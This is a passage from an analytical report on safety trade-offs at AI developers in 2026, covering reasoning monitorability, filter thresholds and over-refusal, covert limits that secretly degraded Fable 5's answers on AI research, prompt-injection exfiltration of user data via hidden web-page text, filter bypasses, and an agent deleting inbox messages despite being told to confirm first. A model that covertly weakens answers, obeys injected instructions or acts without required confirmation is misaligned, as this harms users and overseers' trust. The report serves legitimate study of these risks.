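The most direct test would be an ablation, in which OpenAI trains two smaller models in the same way, one with loops and one without, and compares how easy they are to monitor at the same level of ability. If growing ability explains the decline in monitorability, the two should be about equally easy to monitor. If the looped model is harder to monitor, the design is at least partly responsible. OpenAI may already have run such experiments while developing Astra, since developers usually test a new design at small scale before committing to it.

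A less direct check is to compare what a model can do without written reasoning with what it can do overall. The two normally improve together from one generation to the next. A design that improves what the model can do without written reasoning much faster than the usual trend would be suspect, even if the model also improved overall.

Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), published a week after Astra's release, would make some of this evidence public. It asks companies to report how much reasoning their designs allow between one piece of readable text and the next, and to have outsiders verify the figures. Verifiers could interview employees without needing to see the design, and employees would also have a way to report false figures. The reports would cover internal prototypes as well as products, because a company can abandon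 a design more easily before it has built a leading model around it.

The proposed measure builds on work at Google DeepMind. It counts the successive basic operations on the longest path through the model that does not pass through readable text. For an ordinary transformer, Redwood Research gives this approximation, with each logarithm rounded up:

unwritten depth ≈ layers × (4 × log₂ width + log₂ context length + 17)

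Width is the number of values the model uses to represent each token, and context length is the number of tokens it can read at once. For the invented models in the table, which have a width of 8,192 and a context length of 131,072 tokens, the formula gives 86 operations per layer.

| Design | Calculation | Unwritten depth |
|---|---|---|
| 60 layers, used once | 60 × 86 | 5,160 |
| 60 layers, used twice | 2 × 5,160 | 10,320 |
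| 120 layers, used once | 120 × 86 | 10,320 |
| 60 layers, with 1,000 reasoning steps passed on internally | 1,000 × 5,160 | 5,160,000 |

The last row describes a model that passes its internal state from one step of reasoning to the next without turning it into words. A moderately looped model is much closer to an ordinary model than to this one. Even so, Redwood Research estimates that doubling the depth by looping is equivalent to years of growth in ordinary models. Among open models that reason in text, it found none with a depth above 17,000.

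A developer can calculate this number before training a model, when it is still easy to choose another design. But the number measures only how much reasoning a model could leave unwritten, so a model whose written reasoning has turned into gibberish gets the same score as one that writes clearly. Some designs also score high because they contain long chains of trivial operations, which Redwood Research considers a flaw in its definition. Publishing Astra's depth would therefore show whether the design could plausibly have caused the decline, but not whether it did.

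For this reason, Redwood Research also wants companies to publish evidence about monitorability about every six months, and to let outside experts see the unedited results and run their own tests. Each company would publish a policy on how it trades performance against monitorability when developing new designs. The proposal would require companies to reveal some trade secrets, and it comes from an organisation whose staff had criticised OpenAI over Astra. But it would also help OpenAI if the company is right about the cause, because a verified depth close to Sol's would weaken the main accusation against it.

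## Filters that also block harmless requests

A developer can tighten or loosen a filter within weeks because the filter sits outside the model, whereas changing the model's design means training a new one. Anthropic adjusted Fable 5's filters several times and publicly explained most of the changes. The record shows how much harmless work the company was willing to block and which of those restrictions it later reversed.

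### Choosing a threshold

A classifier in effect scores each request for how likely it is to be dangerous, and the system blocks requests that score above a threshold the developer chooses. A lower threshold catches more misuse but also blocks more harmless work. As an invented example, suppose customers send a million requests, 100 of them dangerous. A narrow filter blocks 0.1% of the harmless requests, and a broad one blocks 5%.

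| | Narrow filter | Broad filter |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests blocked | 80 of 100 | 99 of 100 |
| Harmless requests blocked | about 1,000 | about 50,000 |
| Share of blocked requests that are harmless | 93% | 99.8% |

The narrow filter wrongly blocks only one harmless request in a thousand, but harmless requests are so much more common that it still blocks more than 12 of them for every dangerous one. When misuse is rare, almost everyone a filter blocks is innocent, and their complaints don't show that the developer set it badly.

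The broad filter stops 19 more dangerous requests but blocks about 49,000 more harmless ones, or roughly 2,600 harmless requests for each dangerous one. That is worth doing only if letting one dangerous request through is at least 2,600 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. This is easy to believe for help with a biological weapon but not for help with petty fraud. A developer can lower the ratio with a more accurate classifier, or make each false positive less harmful by sending flagged requests to a weaker model instead of refusing them.

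Another way to reduce the harm from false positives is to flag a conversation without interrupting it. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, describe how Anthropic has Claude judge the safety of each conversation just after it responds. On Fable 5, this caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. That rate would produce nearly 10,000 false alarms in a million conversations, but each would mainly waste a reviewer's time, because the customer would already have the answer. The drawback is that criminals would also get their answers before being flagged. The catch rates are also measured against another classifier's judgments, so they don't account for misuse that both missed.

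### Earlier classifiers

Fable 5's filters grew out of a method that Anthropic published in early 2025 as *Constitutional Classifiers*. The constitution is a written set of rules about which content to allow or block, and a language model uses it to generate training examples for the classifiers. In Anthropic's automated tests, the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. They also made Claude refuse an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and increased the computing needed to run it by 23.7%. An earlier prototype had refused far more harmless requests.

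*Constitutional Classifiers++*, published about a year later, greatly reduced the computation needed by running a lightweight check on all traffic and a more intensive one only on traffic that looked suspicious. Anthropic reported that the system used a fortieth of the computation of a single classifier that read every exchange, and that it refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Opus 5 has a similar arrangement for cybersecurity, in which a simple probe reads the model's internal activity on every request and a second model examines what the probe flags.

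The refusal rates were low partly because Anthropic's older filters blocked only a small selection of questions about biological weapons. By June 2026 the company was no longer certain that this was enough. In its launch announcement for Fable 5, it gave the example of predicting how a genetic change affects the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy. Its newest models beat specialised protein models at this task without specific training, and the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. A filter that covers such research must also cover much of ordinary biology.

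### Fable 5 and biology

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it knowingly sent almost all biology questions to Opus 4.8, a weaker model. That day, its head of product management, Dianne Penn, called the approach "deliberately more conservative" and accepted that some legitimate scientific work would go to Opus 4.8, Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*. The filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions across all subjects, but a biologist would have triggered them constantly.

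Anthropic said the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months while it built a more precise filter. It announced such a filter on August 7, about two months after launch. Staff had rewritten the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In Anthropic's tests, the change reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. People could now ask Fable 5 about lab results, symptoms and school biology, and doctors could get more help with clinical work.

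Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally triggered on harmful content and professional research. If the mix of questions in its tests was typical, the drop means that about 85 of every 100 biology questions that fell back at launch were ones the company later decided Fable 5 could safely answer. The original filter would have blocked many questions unnecessarily, although Anthropic could not have reliably separated them from the rest in June.

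However, Anthropic has described the 85% drop in two ways. The August post applies it to all biology-related fallbacks. *Made with Fable 5.1*, the announcement of the next version, applies it only to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. The second claim is weaker, because mistaken blocks on these requests could fall by 85% while biology-related fallbacks overall fell by much less. Neither announcement gives the number of dangerous requests that each filter missed, so outsiders can't tell whether the finer filter misses more of them.

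Professional biologists gained much less. Fable 5 still passed questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to another model, and Anthropic wrote that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional research or drug development. Since late July, however, these questions had gone to Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* reports that the newer model scored 10.2 percentage points higher on an internal organic chemistry test and 7.7 points higher on predicting how changes to a protein affect its function.

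The timing supports Anthropic's account of its choice. The finer filter took about as long as the company said a delay would have lasted, so waiting for it would have kept Fable 5 from programmers and office workers for two months to spare biologists the crude filter. Releasing the model with the crude filter was clearly better for most customers. Biologists bore nearly all of the loss, though a delay would also have left them without the model for those two months.

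### Cybersecurity and the safety margin

Anthropic explained its thresholds most fully on June 30, when it announced that Fable 5 would return after the US government's export order. It sets its classifiers to trigger on some requests that it knows are probably harmless, and calls this a safety margin. For Fable 5, it made the margin much wider than for any earlier model. It had also doubled the number of people working on these safeguards in the month before launch by moving staff from other teams.

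Blocking a margin of harmless requests helps the filter catch harmful ones that look almost innocent. It also gives some protection against jailbreaks, because many jailbreaks get only slightly past a filter. If the filter blocks only dangerous requests, getting slightly past it gives the attacker something useful. With a wide margin, the same jailbreak may get only an answer that Anthropic would have been willing to give anyway.

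Anthropic says that in the incident behind the export order, Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. It also says every other model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. The company had an interest in playing the incident down, but if its test was sound, the bypass gave attackers nothing new. Anthropic nevertheless trained another classifier, which blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but, by the company's account, interrupts routine coding and debugging more often. Programmers therefore lost some useful help for very little direct protection against attackers, though the new classifier may have helped get the model back on sale.

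Opus 5, released in July, came with narrower cyber filters, which Anthropic expected to trigger about 85% less often than those on Fable 5. Anthropic could narrow them because Opus 5 was worse at turning flaws into working attacks, partly because the company had chosen to leave cyber practice out of its training. Fable 5.1 then came with narrower filters too.

| Model | Searching source code for flaws | Writing exploits, penetration testing, scanning compiled programs | Interventions compared with Fable 5 |
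|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Redirected | Redirected | – |
| Opus 5 | Allowed | Redirected | About 85% fewer |
| Fable 5.1 | Allowed | Redirected | About 60% fewer |

Anthropic attributes part of the improvement in Fable 5.1 to letting users search for flaws. So besides making the filter more accurate, the company began to allow requests that it had blocked on purpose in June, less than three months earlier.

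Taken at face value, the percentages mean Opus 5 has 15 interventions for every 100 on Fable 5, and Fable 5.1 has 40. The two newer models redirect the same three kinds of work, so the difference may reflect a wider safety margin on the stronger model. It may also come from how interventions were measured, because Fable 5.1's figure is an average per session in Anthropic's coding tool, and the Opus 5 announcement doesn't specify a unit.

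A newer model can have stricter filters than its predecessor. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* explains that Opus 5 answers most biology questions itself, while its more capable successor, Opus 5.5, has biology filters similar to Fable 5's. A biologist who moves to Opus 5.5 therefore loses direct answers about virology or toxicology. According to the same page, Anthropic also charges for some requests that it blocks before the model has written anything, including those caught by the biology filter, to discourage coordinated attacks on its filters. Anthropic says false positives are rarest in these categories, but a customer whose harmless question is caught still pays for the blocked request, and then separately for the weaker model's answer.

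### Hidden limits on AI research

One of Fable 5's original safeguards gave users no sign when it was active. If a user asked for help developing frontier language models, such as help with training infrastructure, Fable 5 still answered, but Anthropic made the answer worse. Its methods included altering the user's prompt and steering the model's internal activity. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Anthropic has since rewritten this passage of the system card, but Zvi Mowshowitz preserves the original in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

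Anthropic disclosed the covert limits on Claude Fable 5 in one paragraph of a 319-page document, and AI researchers began protesting within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, calling the hidden loss of access "appalling". By the next day, Anthropic had apologised and promised to make the limits visible. Flagged requests would now go to Opus 4.8, and users would be notified.

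*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's explanation of how a filter's visibility affects its threshold. Users can probe a visible filter by rewording a request until the notice stops appearing, so the developer has to make the filter broader to keep it effective. A hidden filter doesn't give users this feedback, so it can be much narrower. Anthropic had hidden its filter so that it could release the model quickly with few false positives. When it made the filter visible, it warned that it would block more harmless requests.

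Mowshowitz thinks that openly switching to a weaker model does less damage than secretly limiting answers, even if the switch happens in ten times as many cases, because far more users will worry about secret limits than the 0.03% of requests affected would suggest. They will suspect sabotage whenever an answer about machine learning looks odd. Mowshowitz's comparison seems right, because users may build for days on a deliberately weakened answer they trust, whereas they can check an answer or go elsewhere if they know that Opus 4.8 wrote it. Hidden limits would also have prevented outsiders from measuring the loss, because they could not have known which answers were weakened.

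Making the limits visible did not settle whether Anthropic should have them. Willison wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety is hype "to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for its own frontier research while hindering everyone else's.

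Howard's objection works against one of Anthropic's two stated reasons, that AI development as a whole is moving too fast, because a company that exempts itself does little about that. The exemption is at least consistent with the other reason, that rivals might build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards. But the filter screens requests by subject, regardless of how careful the requester is. Anthropic's verification programmes cover cybersecurity and the life sciences, so a rival laboratory with excellent safeguards cannot use them to get the limits lifted. In practice, the restriction is hard to tell apart from one designed purely to hold back competitors.

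The same doubt applies to the filters meant to stop rivals from distilling Anthropic's models. Anthropic argues that the copied abilities could end up in models without safeguards, which is a real risk. But copying also threatens Anthropic's revenue, and any company selling an expensive model would want to prevent it. These filters probably protect the business more than they hurt it.

### Thirty days of customers' data

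Some misuse can't be detected from any single request, however good the classifier is. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one gets through, or spread the steps of a cyberattack over many sessions. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives this as the reason for a rule that came into force with Fable 5. The rule requires the company to keep all prompts and outputs for 30 days, including those of business customers who previously had an agreement that nothing would be stored. Ordinary subscribers noticed no change, because Anthropic already kept their data.

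The rule came with restrictions on Anthropic. By default, its employees could not read the stored conversations. When its systems flagged one, only a small group of approved reviewers could open it, and doing so left a record they could not alter. Anthropic also promised not to train models on the data.

The data retention requirement did not make Fable 5 less capable, but it prevented some of the customers most able to pay for the model from using it. According to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt the model because storing the data would break privacy rules, and Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of it. Unlike the limits on frontier AI development, the requirement had no obvious commercial benefit for Anthropic, which makes it one of the company's more convincing sacrifices.

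The original version lasted less than three months. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes the replacement, which the company designed with more than 100 customers. Each business can keep the data in its own cloud account, Anthropic's automated systems scan it for signs of misuse, and the business's staff review anything suspicious. This should still work against a thief using stolen passwords, since the business wants to catch the thief. It offers less protection if the business itself is responsible for the misuse, though that is presumably rare among large banks and insurers.

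It is more troubling that Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with no stored data before the replacement safeguard was ready. The company planned to introduce the replacement in phases during the autumn. By its own argument, checking each interaction separately and then discarding the data is not enough to detect the most sophisticated attacks.

### Returning blocked skills to vetted users

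A filter that uses only the text of a request can't distinguish a security tester from an attacker. Trusted access schemes add information about who is asking. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how much difference this makes by comparing the same requests at different levels of access.

In the first example, someone asks for working code that exploits a published flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites. Defenders need such code to check that a repair works. An ordinary GPT-5.5 user gets either a warning that the chat was flagged or a refusal and a safer alternative, such as a program that checks for vulnerable versions. A user approved for Trusted Access for Cyber gets the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to try it on.

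The second request is to run the exploit against a live website. GPT-5.5 with trusted access declines and offers to help check systems the user owns. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI initially offered only to defenders of critical infrastructure, writes a program for attacking live sites and tests it successfully on a vulnerable local server. OpenAI says it trained this version mainly to refuse less and did not mean it to be much more capable. Ordinary users therefore mostly lose answers rather than access to a better model. OpenAI's post does not report how often the default filters stop legitimate work.

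Vetted users accept other burdens in exchange for access. They have to identify themselves, and from June 2026 OpenAI required individuals with access to the most permissive models to use phishing-resistant account security. At the highest level, users also accept closer monitoring and limits on what they may use the model for. These conditions matter because a mistake could do serious harm. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) reported that recent testing put GPT-5.5 close to Anthropic's Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting software flaws.

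Anthropic's arrangements differ from OpenAI's mainly for unvetted users. When an unvetted user's request triggers the cyber filter in Anthropic's apps, an older model responds, whereas OpenAI's example shows a warning or a refusal. The older model may also refuse, but it often gives a researcher something useful. For vetted users, Anthropic has a Cyber Verification Program and, since the summer, a similar programme for the life sciences, which it developed with the US government. The life sciences programme lets biologists use Mythos 5.1 with filters suited to professional research. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, however, only a set of US organisations had access. Biologists elsewhere still faced the same loss as in June, except that the fallback model was better.

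Vetting also takes time that a defender may not have. Fortune (2026) reported that the AI company Hugging Face asked a leading US model for help during a security incident and got refusals. It used an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai instead. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, explained that "analyzing an attack looks a lot like preparing one", which is why filters stop so much legitimate security work.

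Attackers blocked by a filter on a leading model can switch to an open model as easily as defenders can. The filter therefore denies attackers only the extra capability the leading model has over the best unfiltered model they can get, and defenders without trusted access lose the same capability. As open models improve, the filter protects less, and the developer has less reason to keep blocking harmless work.

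## Features withheld from finished products

Besides filtering requests, developers decide what a product can do, such as remember past conversations, recognise faces, copy a voice or drive on a freeway. A withheld feature often already works, but the developer is worried about one particular way it could cause harm.

### Four options for a risky feature

A team in this position can leave the feature out, limit it, require a person to confirm each use, or launch it and watch for trouble. OpenAI did all four in one product, ChatGPT agent, which it launched in July 2025. The agent could browse the web, run code and read a user's email and files through connected apps. OpenAI's main worry was prompt injection, the attack that Google DeepMind designed CaMeL to block. The expected harm from such an attack is roughly:

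expected harm = chance the agent meets hidden instructions × chance it obeys × chance other safeguards fail × damage

Leaving a feature out prevents any harm it could add, even if every other safeguard fails. This option is most attractive when the harm would be severe and the developer can't estimate how likely it is. But every user loses the feature, including the great majority who would never have been attacked, and the developer doesn't learn how people would have used it.

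Developers can limit a feature and keep most of its benefit when they can separate safe uses from dangerous ones. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the agent's command-line tool could download images and certain datasets, such as official government data, but could not send requests freely across the internet. Such a limit fails if attackers find a way to do harm through the uses it still allows.

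Confirmation suits actions that are rare and easy for a person to judge, such as payments. In OpenAI's tests, the agent asked before every financial transaction, but before only 91% of all actions that required confirmation, a figure OpenAI considers an underestimate. At that rate, if lapses were independent, the agent would ask every time in only about 39% of tasks with ten such actions (0.91¹⁰). A bigger problem may be that people who have to approve everything stop reading what they approve, or turn off the confirmation requests. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*, which covers a later product for businesses, describes human approval as the default for actions that change data, but whoever builds the agent can alter that setting.

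Launching a feature and watching for problems keeps the whole feature available and produces evidence from actual use. OpenAI also had automated monitors that it could update quickly when it learned of a new attack. But the first victims are harmed before the developer can learn from the attack, so this option is better for small, reversible harms than for data theft, which can't be undone.

### ChatGPT agent without memory

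ChatGPT already had a memory feature, which lets it use details from a person's earlier conversations, but OpenAI disabled it in the agent because hidden instructions might extract those details. Suppose someone who once asked ChatGPT about an illness sends the agent to compare hotels. An attacker could hide text on one hotel's page instructing the agent to add the user's health details to a web address and open it. The attacker's server would then record the details. Without memory, the agent would not have them to send.

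OpenAI's tests gave it good reason to worry. The table shows how often each system resisted attacks while using its visual browser. Operator was OpenAI's earlier browsing agent.

| Attack | Operator (o3 version) | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant instructions on a page | 89% | 95% |
| Stealing data already in the conversation | 80% | 78% |
| Making the agent fetch private data and send it | 75% | 67% |

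The new agent was better at ignoring irrelevant instructions but no better at protecting data, and a third of the attacks in the last row succeeded against it. These figures are for the model without the surrounding monitors and confirmations, so attacks on the complete product should have succeeded less often.

Users had to repeat preferences and background that ordinary ChatGPT already had in memory, and OpenAI published no measure of this inconvenience. The protection was partial because the agent could still read a connected inbox, which may hold more sensitive material than memory does. OpenAI probably accepted that risk because working with people's email and files was a main purpose of the product.

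Three months later, Meta proposed the "Agents Rule of Two", under which an unsupervised agent should have at most two of three properties: it reads untrusted content, it can access private data, or it can change things or communicate externally (Willison, 2025, *New prompt injection papers*). ChatGPT agent had all three even without memory, so it was still risky enough to need supervision under Meta's rule. The rule is design advice, though, and isn't evidence that Meta withheld anything from its own products.

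OpenAI restored memory in the successor to ChatGPT agent. It has retired ChatGPT agent and, in its help page *ChatGPT agent*, directs users to ChatGPT Work, released in July 2026. *Unpacking ChatGPT Work* (Shlok, 2026), an outside examination of the new product, found that ChatGPT Work receives a profile of the user at the start of each task and can search past chats, but can't rewrite the profile. Shlok suspects that OpenAI keeps memory separate from the new agent's computer partly for safety. OpenAI also blocks new memories from some sensitive sources, a much narrower limit than having no memory.

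OpenAI relaxed supervision as well. In 2025, its agent had a "watch mode" that paused it on sensitive sites, such as a logged-in bank account, when the user stopped paying attention. In August 2026, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, ChatGPT Work began completing tasks on some signed-in websites while the user was away. It still asks before consequential actions such as payments.

It is unclear how far the risk had fallen by then. OpenAI's *Hardening Atlas against prompt injection*, about its web browser, calls prompt injection an open challenge. In February 2026, the company added Lockdown Mode, an optional setting for people who want more protection. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), the setting turns off agent mode, deep research and live connections to other apps, and restricts browsing to stored copies of pages so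 that no live request can carry data out. The announcement concedes that the industry's safeguards do not yet fully address some network risks.

In 2025, OpenAI withheld a feature from every user of the agent for safety. By mid-2026, it was largely letting users decide whether to give up features for safety. This accommodates people's different tolerances for risk, but few people change default settings, and OpenAI tells most users that they don't need Lockdown Mode.

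### Faces in photographs

GPT-4 could describe photographs in detail, which made it valuable to blind people. Jonathan Mosen, a blind user who took part in a trial, called the tool "extraordinary", according to IDTechWire's *OpenAI Restricts GPT-4's Facial Recognition Capabilities*. In 2023, OpenAI restricted the model to identifying only public figures, and the app Mosen was using stopped describing people's faces.

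OpenAI's *GPTV System Card* gives the company's reasons as privacy, the laws that govern face analysis, and the danger of biased descriptions. The model could also be wrong, and The Decoder's *OpenAI doesn't want GPT-4 to be used for facial recognition* gives the example of it recognising that someone is a chief executive but attaching the wrong name. This is a mixed case because OpenAI had to comply with the laws on face analysis.

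Naming a stranger threatens privacy much more than describing a face does, and blind testers mostly wanted descriptions. They asked about people they met, people on social media and pictures of themselves. Sighted people get this information by looking around or in a mirror. The restriction therefore blocked a fairly harmless use along with the dangerous one.

Google and Microsoft made similar choices at the time. Google's chatbot Bard deleted pictures of people instead of discussing them, although the company's older visual search tool, Lens, recognised OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in a photograph.

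OpenAI described its refusals in 2023 as "fairly broad but imperfect" and planned to make them more precise. In *How to get rid of the "I'm sorry, I can't help …"*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer complained that GPT-4o, released the following year, still refused whenever a picture showed part of a person, even if the request had nothing to do with identity. There is less public evidence about how later models handle such requests. OpenAI has become more relaxed about faces in other ways, and since October 2026 has let shoppers upload a selfie to see how clothes would look on them.

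### Copied voices

OpenAI developed Voice Engine in late 2022. The model can read text aloud in a voice very close to a particular speaker's, using a 15-second recording of that person. OpenAI used it for the ready-made voices in ChatGPT but did not let the public copy voices with it. *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (OpenAI, March 2024) announced that the company would preview voice copying but "not widely release" it for now, citing the risk of misuse, especially in an election year.

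A small group of partners had been testing OpenAI's Voice Engine since late 2023. They had to get the original speaker's consent and tell listeners that the voice was artificial, while OpenAI watermarked the audio and monitored its use. Doctors at a Rhode Island health system used a video from a school project to restore the voice of a young patient who had lost fluent speech to a brain tumour. Other partners used the tool to give distinctive voices to people who can't speak and to translate videos while keeping the speaker's voice. By limiting access to this group, OpenAI gave up sales and kept these benefits from everyone else.

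This is a fairly convincing sacrifice, because the model was finished, already running in products and had obvious customers. OpenAI also said a wide release should include a check that the speaker had knowingly agreed and a list of prominent people whose voices nobody could copy. Outsiders can use these conditions to judge whether a later release addresses the original worry.

Two and a half years later, ChatGPT still offered a menu of set voices, and OpenAI added several more in October 2026. *OpenAI Voice*, a page from VideoSDK, which sells voice software, lists custom voice cloning among OpenAI's capabilities. This is weak evidence that some business customers can now copy voices.

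### ChatGPT and mental health

On October 14, 2025, Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health. He acknowledged that this had made it "less useful/enjoyable to many users who had no mental health problems". Chief executives rarely describe a safety sacrifice so plainly, although Altman did so while announcing that it would end.

Altman did not list the restrictions, but OpenAI had announced one the month before. The company would move conversations showing acute distress to a slower reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. Legal risk was probably also a motive, since the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT had sued OpenAI that August.

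Users lost some of the warm, open-ended conversation they had liked in earlier versions. Altman wrote that OpenAI had mitigated the serious problems and could relax the restrictions in most cases. In November the company released GPT-5.1, which was warmer by default and offered a wider choice of personalities.

OpenAI did not publish evidence until 13 days after Altman's announcement. It estimated that a recent update had reduced unsatisfactory responses in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%. It also estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The improvement in responses is substantial if OpenAI measured it well, but the company judged them by its own standards, and the reduction does not measure how many people came to less harm.

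OpenAI has kept a narrower form of the restriction. When it stopped automatically switching paying users to slower reasoning in September 2026, it kept the right to switch models "for safety purposes". OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says the company may also use limited context from a person's history in rare, high-risk situations, even if that person has turned memory off. Limiting the restriction to people in danger is a sensible way to reduce the loss to everyone else, provided the system can recognise who is in danger.

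### Waymo's freeway pause

Waymo runs driverless taxis in 15 US metropolitan areas. In November 2026, it offered freeway rides in five of them: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. On November 5, three of its cars drove into a construction zone on a California freeway. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles responded on November 11 by banning Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, for both testing and rides. ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) reports that Waymo suspended freeway rides in all five markets the same day. The order required the suspension in San Francisco and Los Angeles, but Waymo chose to extend it to Phoenix, Miami and Austin, which the order did not cover. The headline of Technopolis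 News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) is therefore wrong, although the article itself describes the wider pause as voluntary.

Only the voluntary part can count as a knowing sacrifice, and the motives for it were mixed. Waymo said it was evaluating its cars' performance. But another incident in Texas, days after California had called the service an imminent hazard, would have been very damaging and might have prompted other regulators to act. Passengers lost faster trips, and Waymo lost any business that depended on them. Waymo continued to offer rides on city streets and to test on freeways with trained staff behind the wheel.

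The pause may seem odd beside Waymo's crash record. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) quotes the company's figure of 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, over about 271 million miles. Together the two numbers imply:

expected with human drivers = 841 ÷ 0.82 ≈ 1,026 injury crashes

actual = 1,026 − 841 ≈ 185 injury crashes

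An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers, with 1.28 crashes per million miles compared with 4.06, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Hughes (2026) cautions in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* that crash data is much harder to sort through for driverless cars than for human drivers.

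These figures, even if accurate, don't show whether the cars should drive on freeways, because they are averages that probably come mostly from city streets. A car can be safer than a human driver overall and still be dangerous around road crews. Waymo reported no injuries or collisions in the November construction-zone incidents, but a car that enters a closed lane at freeway speed could kill several workers. The pause most clearly protects road workers. Its effect on total injuries is uncertain, because passengers who switch to human-driven cars may face a higher risk.

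Waymo stopped freeway rides in May 2026 after its cars drove into construction zones, and it recalled the fleet for a software update. Freeway rides resumed in late July, as Holt (2026) reported in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, but the same kind of failure returned about 14 weeks later. On November 28, Hale (2026) reported in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* that Waymo had issued another recall after its cars entered closed freeway lanes 11 times. Waymo had no final fix, and the cars were staying off freeways.

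### How these choices go wrong

A developer can withhold a feature only from its own customers, and this limit matters more when the feature endangers other people. When OpenAI turned off the agent's memory, it protected its own users' data regardless of what other companies sold. Voice cloning mainly endangers other people, and a fraudster needs only one supplier. The startup ElevenLabs had opened its cloning service to the public more than a year before OpenAI announced its limited preview. OpenAI's restraint may therefore have prevented little fraud, while patients outside the pilot still went without its tool. Similarly, one reply on the OpenAI forum advised developers annoyed by refusals about faces to switch to another company's image model.

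Users may also build a less safe substitute. OpenClaw is an agent that people run on their own computers, where it can keep files, databases and notes from one task to the next. Willison (2026) quoted a user who had told OpenClaw to "confirm before acting" and then watched it delete messages from an inbox. The user couldn't stop it from a phone and had to run to the computer. The confirmation was only an instruction, which the model could fail to follow. A product can instead enforce confirmation with separate software that blocks the action until the user approves. People had many reasons to choose OpenClaw, so the incident doesn't show that OpenAI's caution drove anyone to it. Still, it shows why a developer should compare a withheld feature with the versions that some users will get elsewhere with fewer safeguards.

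The most common failure in these cases is lifting a restriction without good evidence that the risk has fallen. Waymo could at least cite a specific repair in July, though it proved inadequate. OpenAI gave a weaker reason in September 2026, when it changed the default for people newly connecting their health data to ChatGPT. Unless they choose otherwise, ChatGPT can now use the data when relevant without asking each time, though it still asks before sensitive actions such as emailing the data to someone. OpenAI explained that more than 70% of users had already chosen this setting. That figure is evidence of what most people find convenient, but it doesn't show how often the data leaks. Users who prefer to be asked each time now have to find the setting themselves.

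## Holding back or delaying a whole model

When a developer withholds a feature, customers keep the rest of the product. But a developer may worry about a model as a whole, or be unable to separate its dangerous skills from its useful ones. In either case, the developer can give the model only to selected users, release it later, delay its own staff's use of it, or put off training it.

| Choice | What the developer gives up | What the time is for |
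|---|---|---|
| Limited release | Sales to everyone outside the selected group | Letting defenders repair weaknesses before attackers get the same tool |
| Later release | Sales, and perhaps some of its lead over rivals | Testing the model and building filters |
| Later internal use | Help from its best model, including with research | Checking how the model behaves before it can touch company systems |
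| Later training | An earlier launch, and some progress towards later models | Protecting the weights and improving alignment methods before the model exists |

Delaying a model's release does not reduce the dangers inside the company. A thief can steal the weights of an unreleased model, and a badly behaved model can damage the company's systems as soon as staff connect it to them. Delaying internal use reduces the risk of damage but not of theft. Delaying training postpones both risks, because the model does not exist yet.

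The earlier a delay comes, the harder it is for outsiders to check. Customers notice when a product is missing, but they can't tell a training run that started six weeks late from one the company had always planned to start then.

### GPT-2 and the first Claude

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that could continue a news story or an essay for several paragraphs. The company worried that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse, so it published only a version with 124 million parameters. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. During the delay, OpenAI and outside researchers studied how convincing readers found the text and how well software could detect it.

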